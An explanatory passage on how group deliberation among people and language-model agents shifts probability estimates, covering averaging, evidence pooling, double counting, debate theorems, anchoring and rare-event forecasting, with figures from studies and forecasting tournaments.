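In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two explanations for why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One is that random errors near the ends of the scale don't cancel. If the best forecast is 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 15 points too low. Forecasts of 99%, 95% and 80% average 91%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 95%.

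The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays moderate. If an event starts with even odds, three separate pieces of evidence that each justify 70% together justify 93%, as with the three independent agents earlier. But if three people each know one piece, their average forecast is only 70%. Multiplying the log-odds of that average by three corrects this. If all three had read the same poll, the correction would make the forecast badly overconfident.

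Discussion can have the same effect as extremizing. If the three people describe their evidence to one another, each can move to 93%, a large extremity shift that is fully justified. Extremizing the forecast afterwards would push it above 99.9%. Teams that share their information well should therefore need less extremizing than people who work alone. Copies of one model that read the same documents should also need less, because they have no separate evidence to pool.

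A fixed factor applies the same adjustment to every question, but a team that compares sources can discover that its three reports all rely on the same poll and keep its estimate at 70%.

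## Why would additional rounds push estimates outward?

Additional rounds can push a panel's estimates outward because the agents combine separate evidence or because they count the same evidence more than once. Agents that only average one another's estimates should not move outward. Mathematical models of these ways of updating predict different paths over several rounds, so a debate's path is some evidence of how its agents are updating.

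### Averaging

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of everyone's:

xᵢ(next) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Becker's formula for how people revise numerical estimates is a special case.

Suppose three agents start at 60%, 70% and 90%, and each puts half the weight on its own estimate and a quarter on each of the others. In round 2 they are at 70%, 72.5% and 77.5%, and in round 3 they are all between 72% and 75%. They converge on 73.3%, the average of the starting estimates. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks by three quarters every round, so extra rounds soon make little difference.

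People often remain attached to their first opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to the model:

xᵢ(next) = λ × (weighted average) + (1 − λ) × xᵢ(round 1)

Here λ measures how open a person is to influence. If λ is 0.5, the same three agents settle at about 66%, 71% and 83%, and they don't reach agreement however many more rounds they run.

An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers in it. In both models, estimates therefore stay within their starting range, and three agents that all start at 60% stay at 60%. Human groups sometimes move outside their starting range. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) cites research on juries setting punitive damages, where the jury's award was often at least as high as the highest amount any juror had favored before deliberating.

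### Pooling separate evidence

Averaging is the wrong rule when each agent holds different evidence. Let ℓ₀ be the log-odds everyone would have given before seeing any evidence, and ℓᵢ the log-odds of agent i's estimate. If the agents' evidence is independent, it adds up to

ℓ(pooled) = ℓ₀ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₀) + … + (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Subtracting ℓ₀ from each estimate ensures that the shared starting point counts only once.

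Three agents might start from even odds and each estimate 60% after looking at their evidence. Even odds make ℓ₀ zero, and 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.41. If their evidence is independent, the pooled log-odds are 1.22, which is a probability of 77%. If they all looked at the same evidence, it should be counted only once, and the right answer is still 60%.

Pooling moves estimates away from the shared starting point, which need not be 50%. If the three agents had started at 80% and each lowered their estimates to 70% for independent reasons, the pooled estimate would be 44%.

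Glaeser and Sunstein show the same thing for quantities. In their example, three people estimate an unknown quantity that they expect to be around 0, and this expectation counts as much as four pieces of evidence. Their private signals are 0, 1 and 2. Each person alone divides their signal by five, which gives estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Once they share their signals, they divide the sum of 3 by seven, and all arrive at 0.43. This is higher than any member's initial estimate, even though everyone reasoned correctly.

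For rational agents that all read each other, this justifies only one outward move, because they have all the evidence by round 2. Evidence can take longer to spread if agents read only some of the others. In a ring of three agents that each read one neighbor, a piece of evidence needs two exchanges to reach everybody, so movement in round 3 can still be reasonable.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also states that a rational agent cannot expect new information to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose one of the three agents is at 60% and has not yet read the others, whose evidence is as strong as its own but may point either way. There is a 28% chance that both agree with it, which would take it to 77%. There is a 48% chance that one agrees and the other disagrees, which would leave it at 60%, and a 24% chance that both disagree, which would take it to 40%. The average of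 these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%. For the same reason, a calibrated panel's average estimate over a fixed set of claims stays constant.

### Counting the same evidence again

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines persuasion bias as a failure to account for repetition in the information people receive. For instance, someone who hears a claim from two friends may not consider that one friend got it from the other.

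In its most extreme form, an agent treats everyone's latest estimate as new, independent evidence in every round. If the agents start from even odds, each one's log-odds become

ℓᵢ(next) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

When three agents agree, the log-odds triple every round. In a milder form of this error, the agents recognize that the latest estimates are updates but count the original estimates again each time an agent repeats them. The table compares both forms with averaging and correct pooling for three agents that all start at 60%.

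| What the agents do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average their estimates | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pool identical evidence correctly | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pool independent evidence correctly | 60% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Count the original estimates again each round | 60% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Count the latest estimates as new each round | 60% | 77% | 97.5% | 99.998% |

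If the evidence is independent, agents that double count it are right in round 2 and go wrong only from round 3 onward. An experimenter who stops after one exchange can't tell them from agents that pool evidence correctly without knowing what evidence each agent had.

Even slight double counting becomes serious in a long debate. Suppose three agents start at 60%, and in each exchange every agent adds a tenth of each other agent's latest log-odds to its own. Their estimates reach 67% after three exchanges, which might look like a reasonable adjustment, and 97% after twelve.

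Adding agents has a similar effect to adding rounds. If all agents have the same evidence, and it supports an estimate of 60%, one naive exchange raises their estimates to 77% with three agents, 88% with five and 98% with ten. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who overlook such shared sources "Credulous Bayesians", and prove that discussion can make them more confident and less accurate. They also show that a larger group of such people can be less accurate than a smaller one.

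DeMarzo and colleagues' model concerns estimates of a quantity, for which double counting has a different effect. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) explain in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* that people in this model average the estimates they hear and add up how precise they think those estimates are. The average stays within the starting range, while people become more confident in it than they should be. A group guessing the height of a tower would become too sure of a moderate figure. But the probability of a yes/no claim combines the estimate and the confidence in a single number, so the same mistake pushes it towards 0 or 100%.

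Brandts and colleagues tested the model on groups of four people. Each person received a noisy hint about a hidden number and then exchanged estimates with some of the others for 16 periods. Each group did this four times, with a new number each time. The experimenters paid participants for accuracy and showed them a diagram of who heard from whom.

When the four people sat in a circle and each exchanged estimates with two neighbors, the group's estimates moved towards giving every hint equal weight, which was correct because the hints were equally reliable. In an uneven network, the model predicted weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and after some practice the actual weights came close to this. The people whose hints had weights of 19% and 36% each sent their estimates to two others, but the one with 36% sent them to the best-connected person, who passed the influence on.

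This is good evidence that people fail to correct for repetition, even when they can see a map of the network. They entered only estimates, not how sure they were, so the result is not evidence that their confidence grows without limit. *The effects of recursive communication dynamics on belief updating* (2020) concludes that the outcome of a conversation between two people depends partly on self-reinforcing dynamics, not only on what they know.

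Agents can avoid double counting if they exchange the evidence itself and keep track of it. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of such agents. They might discuss whether a patient has lung cancer, with each agent starting with some of the facts, such as whether the patient smokes or has an abnormal X-ray. Each agent keeps a list of the facts it has encountered and calculates its belief from that list, so hearing about the X-ray again changes nothing. More rounds can change beliefs only until every agent has heard every fact. Language model agents also exchange reasons, but a reworded argument is harder to recognize as a repeat than an entry on a list.

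### A theorem about the average run

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, debate doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is another example, since it may rise or fall but doesn't change on average.

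Their model resembles an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching color for each.

The proof takes one line. Suppose the urn holds n balls and a share p of them stand for the right answer. The agent reads m answers. If the agents who gave them have the same average belief p, then mp of those answers will be right on average. The expected share after the exchange is

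(np + mp) / (n + m) = p

The condition about the average belief holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when the agents are arranged in a ring, because chance differences soon leave an agent's belief above or below the average belief of the agents it reads. It also fails if a designer makes right answers more persistent than wrong ones.

The theorem is about the average over many runs, and a single run can go far astray. Take three agents whose urns hold the equivalent of one ball, of which 0.6 stands for the right answer. (The amounts need not be whole numbers, and a small total represents a weakly held belief.) After one exchange, the possible results are:

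| Right answers among the three | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15% |
| One | 28.8% | 40% |
| Two | 43.2% | 65% |
| Three | 21.6% | 90% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is still 60%. But in 35% of runs the agents now favor a wrong answer, and the agents' estimates are now an average of 20 points from 50%, up from 10. If a run has fallen to 15%, there is a 61% chance that all three agents will answer wrongly again and lower it to 9%. Occasional large recoveries offset these losses in the average, but that doesn't help someone who sees only one run.

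Expected belief can therefore stay constant while overconfidence grows. For example, agents might begin with 60% confidence in an answer on many yes/no questions and be right 60% of the time. After one exchange in this model, their average confidence in the answer they favor is 70%, but they are right only 53% of the time. The effect is smaller when the agents hold their initial beliefs more firmly. With ten balls in each urn instead of one, average confidence would rise by only half a percentage point.

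The agents mistakenly treat one another's answers as fresh evidence, when those answers come from beliefs they already share. This is double counting again, but the agents exchange random answers instead of exact probabilities, and the long-run effect is different. As answers accumulate, each new one shifts the agents' beliefs less. Their beliefs eventually settle at a level that depends heavily on the random answers given in the first few rounds and is usually well short of certainty.

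### When debate should improve the answer

A 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues seems to contradict this result, since it shows that debate can make the right answer more likely. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that both are correct under different conditions. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent starts with a response that clearly favors the truth, and that the others can update on it. Choi and colleagues' agents are all alike, so none has anything to contribute that the others lack.

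Hu and colleagues' updating rule multiplies the likelihoods of the agents' responses under each possible explanation. Multiplying likelihoods is the same as adding log-odds, so this is another form of pooling. The rule assumes that an agent's next response depends only on the underlying explanation and not on what the agents have already said. This is a strange assumption for several rounds of debate, in which agents read and often adopt one another's answers. It is most plausible in the first exchange. In later rounds, multiplying in copied responses would count the same evidence twice.

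### Is accuracy really flat?

Choi and colleagues tested their theorem on debates among five copies of one small model, using seven sets of questions. They plotted the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and described the lines as essentially flat. However, the plot seems to begin after the first exchange, because its first values for mathematics are far below the model's accuracy alone. The table shows both sets of values for Qwen2.5 7B.

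| Questions | Answering alone | After one exchange | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81% | 54% | 49% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 77% | 73% |
| Professional medicine | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Formal logic | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Completing a passage | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Common sense | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Choosing the better response | 48% | 46% | 46% |

Four of the seven rows fit the theorem well. On arithmetic and school mathematics, agents' accuracy fell sharply in the first exchange, and on formal logic it fell gradually over the later ones. Some of the loss in mathematics may come from agents not giving their answers in the required format. Choi and colleagues found that changing only the method of extracting answers changed a single agent's accuracy on school mathematics by 21 points.

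A more direct test supports the theorem. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of debates on formal logic five times from the same point and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. Accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in six comparisons covering two models. The agents were connected in a ring, an arrangement to which the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

The theorem also helps explain why voting did better than debating. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, because some of their errors cancel. In the theorem's model, debate doesn't improve the average agent's accuracy, and in practice it makes the agents' errors more alike. Over all seven sets, a vote on Qwen's independent answers was right 77% of the time, compared with 74% after two exchanges and 70% after five.

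These tests measured how often agents were right, and the agents gave no probabilities, so the results leave open whether stated confidence rises.

### A pull beyond the starting range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, recorded probabilities in every round and compared them with the averaging models. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms and named the five most likely of 42 diseases, with a probability for each. They then revised their answers five times. Before each revision, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbor in a ring, including short explanations. The experiment covered ten cases and three models, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 90 runs.

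In one run, Llama-3.1-70B agents that began with nearly identical estimates raised the probability of Covid from 60% to 93%. Averaging can't produce this. To account for it, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden "anchor", a probability towards which it keeps moving whatever its neighbor says:

change in estimate = α × (neighbor's estimate − own estimate) + βᵢ × (anchorᵢ − own estimate)

The first term is ordinary averaging, with the same strength α for all three agents. The second is the pull of the anchor, whose strength βᵢ can differ between agents. The equation reduces to DeGroot's model if βᵢ is zero, and becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor is the agent's own first estimate.

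For example, agents might all start at 60% and have anchors at 95%. If β is 0.34, the average found for Llama, each revision covers about a third of the remaining distance to the anchor. The agents move to 72%, 80% and 85% in the first three revisions and reach 91% after the fifth. Their movement slows as they approach the anchor, whereas double counting would keep moving them towards certainty.

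Pokharel and Dantu chose the values of α, β and the anchors that best fitted the observed changes. An equation with more adjustable values almost always fits better, so they also tested the equation by fitting it to two runs of a case and predicting the third. In the last three rows of the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score means worse than that.

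| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the starting range by over 10 points | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Average distance outside it | 22 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| Prediction score: DeGroot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Prediction score: Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Prediction score: anchors | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |

The first two rows cover the probability of the correct disease. The anchor equation was clearly better for Llama, but plain averaging was better for gpt-oss. The anchor equation's score of −0.94 for gpt-oss is due to a single case, though without that case it would still score only about zero. Averaging also described gpt-oss poorly, since it explained only 13% of the variation in the changes and can't account for the runs that left the starting range.

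An estimate leaving the range of the starting estimates is weaker evidence of an outward push than it seems. Each run has three starting estimates and fifteen later ones. If estimates fluctuated at random with no trend, at least one of the fifteen would fall outside that range in 98% of runs. When Pokharel and Dantu counted departures of as little as 2 points, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs. Only the large departures, mostly Llama's, need an explanation other than chance.

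Random fluctuation could also explain part of the anchor equation's success. An unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like a pull towards the middle. Pure noise around a fixed value would give the anchor equation a score of about 0.5, close to Llama's 0.44. But noise alone would also make β close to 1, so it is probably not the whole explanation. The experiment also had no reflection control, and its first prompt differed from the later ones. Llama might have moved just as far if each agent had reread only its own answer.

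Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge these limits. Each run provides only five changes per agent, and the margin of error for β included zero for 46% of Llama's agents and 87% of gpt-oss's. They inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than looking for them inside the models. For the Covid case, the equation scored 0.81 in one test on unseen runs and −0.12 in another, where it apparently had to predict a whole run from its starting estimates. The equation is therefore a doubtful guide to the effect of a sixth or tenth revision.

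The movement did not bring the models closer to the correct diagnosis either. Llama moved the most, and its final diagnosis was correct least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models.

### Which model fits the debates

Averaging, pooling and double counting all predict that agents will become more alike, and this is the best-supported prediction. Most of this change happens early. Batra and colleagues found that the first exchange accounted for well over half of the independence lost over twelve exchanges. The urn model also predicts that early rounds matter most, but it predicts too much disagreement. If agents' beliefs settled at 70%, three of them would give the same answer only 37% of the time, whereas nearly all of Batra and colleagues' divided groups became unanimous.

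Averaging alone doesn't explain the outward shift, at least for Llama-3.1-70B. Extreme double counting doesn't fit either, because it would push estimates too high. With one neighbor and even prior odds, an agent's log-odds would double every round, taking it from 60% to over 99.9% after five revisions. The rise would be even faster if the prior odds were equal across all 42 diseases. The agents in the Covid run reached 93%. Partial double counting or an anchor could produce that figure, but Pokharel and Dantu compared the anchor equation only with averaging.

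The bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates need another explanation. When two opponents each say they have a 64% chance of winning, their estimates are evidence for opposite outcomes. Averaging the estimates puts each side at 50%, and so does adding their log-odds, however many times this is repeated. Confidence on both sides can rise only if each debater gives more weight to its own case than to its opponent's.

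Some large movements come from correcting a mistake rather than from combining numbers. The forecasting agents that noticed they had misread a question's date moved in the opposite direction from what double counting would predict. None of these formulas represents such corrections, so they are more useful for rounds in which agents have nothing new to say.

Evidence is also scarcest for those rounds. No experiment described here has given agents identical evidence, started them at the same moderate probability, and tracked their stated probabilities over many rounds against a reflection control. If such agents started at 60%, they should stay there if they pool the evidence correctly and keep climbing if they double count it. Batra and colleagues included a reflection control in their twelve-exchange debates, but they measured agreement on answers rather than stated probabilities.

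## Does deliberation inflate estimates of rare events?

No published experiment appears to follow language models' estimates of events below 5% over several rounds of debate, so it is unclear whether deliberation inflates them. Research on people suggests two opposing effects. Group polarization should push a panel that starts at 1% towards zero, because the panel already leans strongly towards "no". But people who think about how an event could happen tend to judge it more likely, and a panel discussing a rare event spends much of its time considering how it could happen.

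Inflation here means a rise that the evidence doesn't justify. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but someone who plans for disasters would now expect ten times as many. Such a mistake barely affects the Brier score. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens the score by 0.009², or about 0.00008, on average, while an error of 5 percentage points worsens it by 0.0025.

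### Spelling out how it could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because the parts bring to mind possibilities that the general description does not. Suppose "the dam fails" has a support of 1 and "the dam holds" has a support of 99, so the judged probability of failure is 1%. Someone then asks about failure from flooding, an earthquake, poor maintenance or any other cause, and these parts have a combined support of 2.2. The judged probability of failure rises to 2.2% without any new information about the dam.

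Discussion can also lower the estimate. If it lists the spillway, the inspections and the reinforced foundations, support for "the dam holds" might grow from 99 to 150, and the estimate would fall to 0.7%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions.

Added support for an event raises its estimated probability by a larger proportion when the event is rare. Doubling the support raises an estimate of 50% to 67%, an increase of about a third, but raises an estimate of 1% to almost 2%, nearly doubling it.

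Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election rated a Carter victory as more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Derek Koehler argued in a 1991 review of such studies that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to explain or imagine it, and then find it harder to see the alternatives. But neither candidate's victory was a rare event in such a close election, so these results don't show how large the effect would be for an event with a 1% chance.

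Philip Tetlock found that experts also inflate their estimates when they consider detailed scenarios. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan and raised their probabilities for many of them at once, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view were more affected than those committed to one big idea.

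The total probability is good evidence of inflation because an expert who has really learned something about a set of mutually exclusive outcomes has to lower some probabilities when raising others. A rise in a single estimate is weaker evidence, since the scenario may have reminded the expert of a real possibility.

This suggests that, for a panel of models, the prompt may matter more than the number of rounds. Agents will unpack either an attack or its failure, depending on whether they are told to find ways it could succeed or what would stop it.

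### Months of discussion about very small risks

The longest human discussions of rare events did not inflate probability estimates much. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

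*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. The AI figures come from a later report on the same tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

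Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers find this puzzling if the participants were rational agents weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when nothing will prove them wrong for decades. The result is moderate evidence that deliberation does not strongly inflate estimates of rare events, since the superforecasters heard months of argument about how AI could end humanity and still put the chance below half a percent.

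*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This doesn't settle which group was closer to the truth, and doing well on such questions may be weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for 2100.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023 that recorded participants' estimates before and after they discussed the question. It brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people "concerned" about AI. Over eight weeks, they wrote to one another on a forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them forecast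 the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

| | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median estimate rose by a fifth, but their average fell by 15%. The group's lowest forecast became a thousand times higher, with no visible effect on the average. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

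The concerned group's forecasts shifted more clearly, with six members lowering theirs and none raising them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and this news came from outside the project. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived.

The gap between the two medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but only 8% in log-odds. No comparison group forecast again after eight weeks without discussion, so we can't attribute even these small changes to the debate. The participants had also joined because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views may be harder to persuade than a language model.

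The choice of question changed the estimates far more than the discussion did. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. Most of the skeptics' increase from 0.12% presumably comes from the longer period and the inclusion of milder outcomes, such as very low human well-being. But the survey also split these outcomes into mutually exclusive items, and support theory predicts that this alone would raise the total.

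Debate can also lead a panel to adopt an assumption that wasn't in the question. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The increase was sensible because the assumption changed the question. But a panel that spends three rounds discussing what such an AI might do could mistakenly give the higher figure as its answer to the original question.

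### The arithmetic can go either way

Even without any psychological effects, the way agents combine small probabilities can raise or lower the group's estimate. Suppose three agents put an event at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They all reach 3.7% if they average their probabilities, but 1.0% if they average their log-odds.

The plain average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the lowest agent moved from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average would still be 3.7%, while the log-odds average would fall to about 0.01%. Neither rule is right in every case, because the agent at 10% may have found a real danger that the others missed or may have misread the question.

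Settling on 3.7% raises the median from 1%, which looks like inflation, but leaves the average unchanged at 3.7%. How the estimates are summarized would also matter in the adversarial collaboration, where a compromise between the two groups' final medians of 0.12% and 20% would be 10% with a plain average but 1.7% with a log-odds average.

Double counting can move small probabilities even further, in a direction that depends on what the agents count twice. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1%, and one clue raises its probability to 2%, roughly doubling the odds from 1:99 to 1:49. If three agents all know the base rate and the clue, the right estimate is 2% however long they talk.

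| What the agents do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the shared clue once | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Treat each repetition of the clue as a new clue | 2% | 7.7% | 85% |
| Add up one another's whole estimates, base rate included | 2% | 0.0009% | practically zero |

In the second row, each agent counts the clue three times in round 2. In round 3, each agent receives three estimates that each count the clue three times, so it counts the clue nine times. After these two exchanges, the agents estimate that an event with a 2% probability is likely.

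The third row shows what happens if agents treat each 2% estimate as separate evidence that the event is unlikely. After one exchange, they multiply the three odds of 1 to 49 and get 1 to 117,649. Each estimate mostly reflects the base rate, which the agents have now counted three times.

Real debates could contain both errors. The estimate should drift up if the agents mostly repeat the vivid details of a case, and down if they mostly remind one another that such events are rare. A reader can check the transcript to see which they repeat more, but this only roughly indicates how much each repetition influenced the estimate.

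### A Delphi panel made of language models

In the closest available experiment on models, *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method to estimating risks. Each panel has five agents running the same model with different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Between rounds, a separate language model instance, the mediator, summarizes the range and average of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values.

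The accuracy tests used only round 1, so they don't show whether discussion helps or harms accuracy. Panels estimated how often various AI agents had succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated strongly with the true rates (0.91 to 0.98). These are good results, but an average error of 5 points would make an estimate of a 1% risk useless.

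Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts with language models. In the first study, experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI assistance would succeed in developing malware, given a 25% chance of success without AI. Human and model panels gave estimates of roughly 27% to 82%, depending on how capable the AI was, which is far above the probability of a rare event. GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

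The second study, about ransomware, shows how the feedback affected disagreement.

| Average difference per task | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas running on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Between models with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Disagreement among the personas fell by about four fifths, but nearly all of the disagreement between the models remained. This is less surprising given that GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 sat on separate panels and never saw each other's estimates. A panel whose five agents agree to within half a point can therefore look more precise than it is, since running the same panel on another model would change the answer by several points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the round-1 spread and from the differences between models.

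These figures measure spread, so they don't show whether estimates rose or fell. The two questions about counts give some indication of direction. Asked how many criminal groups would use the most capable AI for ransomware, the Opus panel gave an average of 176 in round 1 and a median of 175 in round 2. For the GPT-5.1 panel, both figures were 27. Comparing an average with a median is not ideal, but neither panel seems to have raised its estimate much.

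In one case, a panel moved in the wrong direction. The agents had to estimate the ransom that victims pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount for victims who pay. Because the question was ambiguous, four of the five Opus agents instead started from the average over all victims, $165,000. The fifth started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000.

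The mediator then reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. The fifth agent cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the agent in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had factored the payment rate into the ransom. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all ten agents gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000.

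That example involved an amount of money, but the same thing could happen to a small probability. Suppose four agents estimate 0.1% and a fifth has a sound reason to estimate 5%. If the fifth deferred to the others, the panel would lose that warning and its estimate would stay too low. Herding moves a panel towards its majority, and for rare events the majority's estimate will often be near zero.

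The models' explanations also suggest that the feedback influenced them. About half of all their explanations mentioned the panel's average or other feedback, compared with 0.6% of humans' explanations. Round 1 had no feedback, so nearly every explanation in round 2 must have mentioned it. Humans also moved towards their panel's average but rarely said so.

In the third study, models gave lower estimates than people of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure. The models' panels therefore don't inflate estimates of every danger, though the comparison again can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the models' initial estimates.

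### Small probabilities before any debate

A panel's later rounds start from its agents' round 1 answers, so it helps to know whether models already inflate small probabilities when they work alone.

Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing unpacking when they had GPT-5.1 forecast sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to occur. The probabilities should have added up to 100% but often didn't. The average squared error was 0.224 for sets of three or more outcomes and 0.047 for pairs of opposites. If these errors are squared gaps between the total and 100%, the typical gaps were about 47 and 22 percentage points.

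Support theory would predict the larger gap for longer lists, but a longer list also adds up more random errors. Averaging ten forecasts per question helps separate the two explanations. If the gaps were pure noise, averaging should have removed at least two thirds of them. It removed 42%, so a good part of the inconsistency was systematic. However, a squared error doesn't show whether the totals were above or below 100%, and only totals above 100% would indicate inflation.

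The usual forecasting scores are a poor measure of calibration at low probabilities. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested 12 models on 464 questions, but its Brier scores average over likely and unlikely events. Scoring only the forecasts below 10% would still group 9% with 0.01%, and a tenfold error in the smallest forecasts would barely change the score. Checking such forecasts also takes many questions, because even if a model correctly gives 50 independent events a 2% chance each, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens.

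The same study included a rough counterpart to Carroll's experiment on imagination. Models wrote a scene set after the event, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. This made most models' forecasts less accurate, and o3's Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199. Because the models could choose which outcome to narrate, the result does not show that storytelling made events seem more likely.

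Corrections fitted to ordinary forecasts are risky for rare events. Alur and colleagues multiplied their system's log-odds by √3, but found that a factor of 2.27 would have scored best. Multiplying by √3 turns a forecast of 1% into 0.035%, and multiplying by 2.27 turns it into 0.003%. Their results don't show that events forecast at 1% are that rare, because the best factor depends on all the questions together. The correction that Li and colleagues fitted to their debating agents pulls forecasts towards 30%, so it would raise the 1% instead.

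One theory of human judgment implies that more thought should reduce inflation. In the Bayesian Sampler model, a person estimates a probability by calling examples to mind and then moderates the result with a prior that favors the middle of the scale. If the prior counts as one extra example on each side, then with n examples and a true chance of p, the average estimate is

(np + 1) / (n + 2)

For an event with a 1% probability, the estimate is 9.2% from ten examples, 2.0% from a hundred and 1.1% from a thousand. Averaging the estimates of ten people who each considered ten examples still gives 9.2%, because each person applied the prior separately. If they pooled their hundred examples before applying the prior, the estimate would fall to 2.0%.

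*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found signs that models behave similarly. When models such as GPT-4 judged the same probability repeatedly, their answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends, as the theory predicts. However, other kinds of noise on a scale with fixed ends could produce the same pattern, and the models tested are now several generations old. If the theory holds for models, debate should lower inflated estimates when agents share actual cases, but not when they share only numbers.

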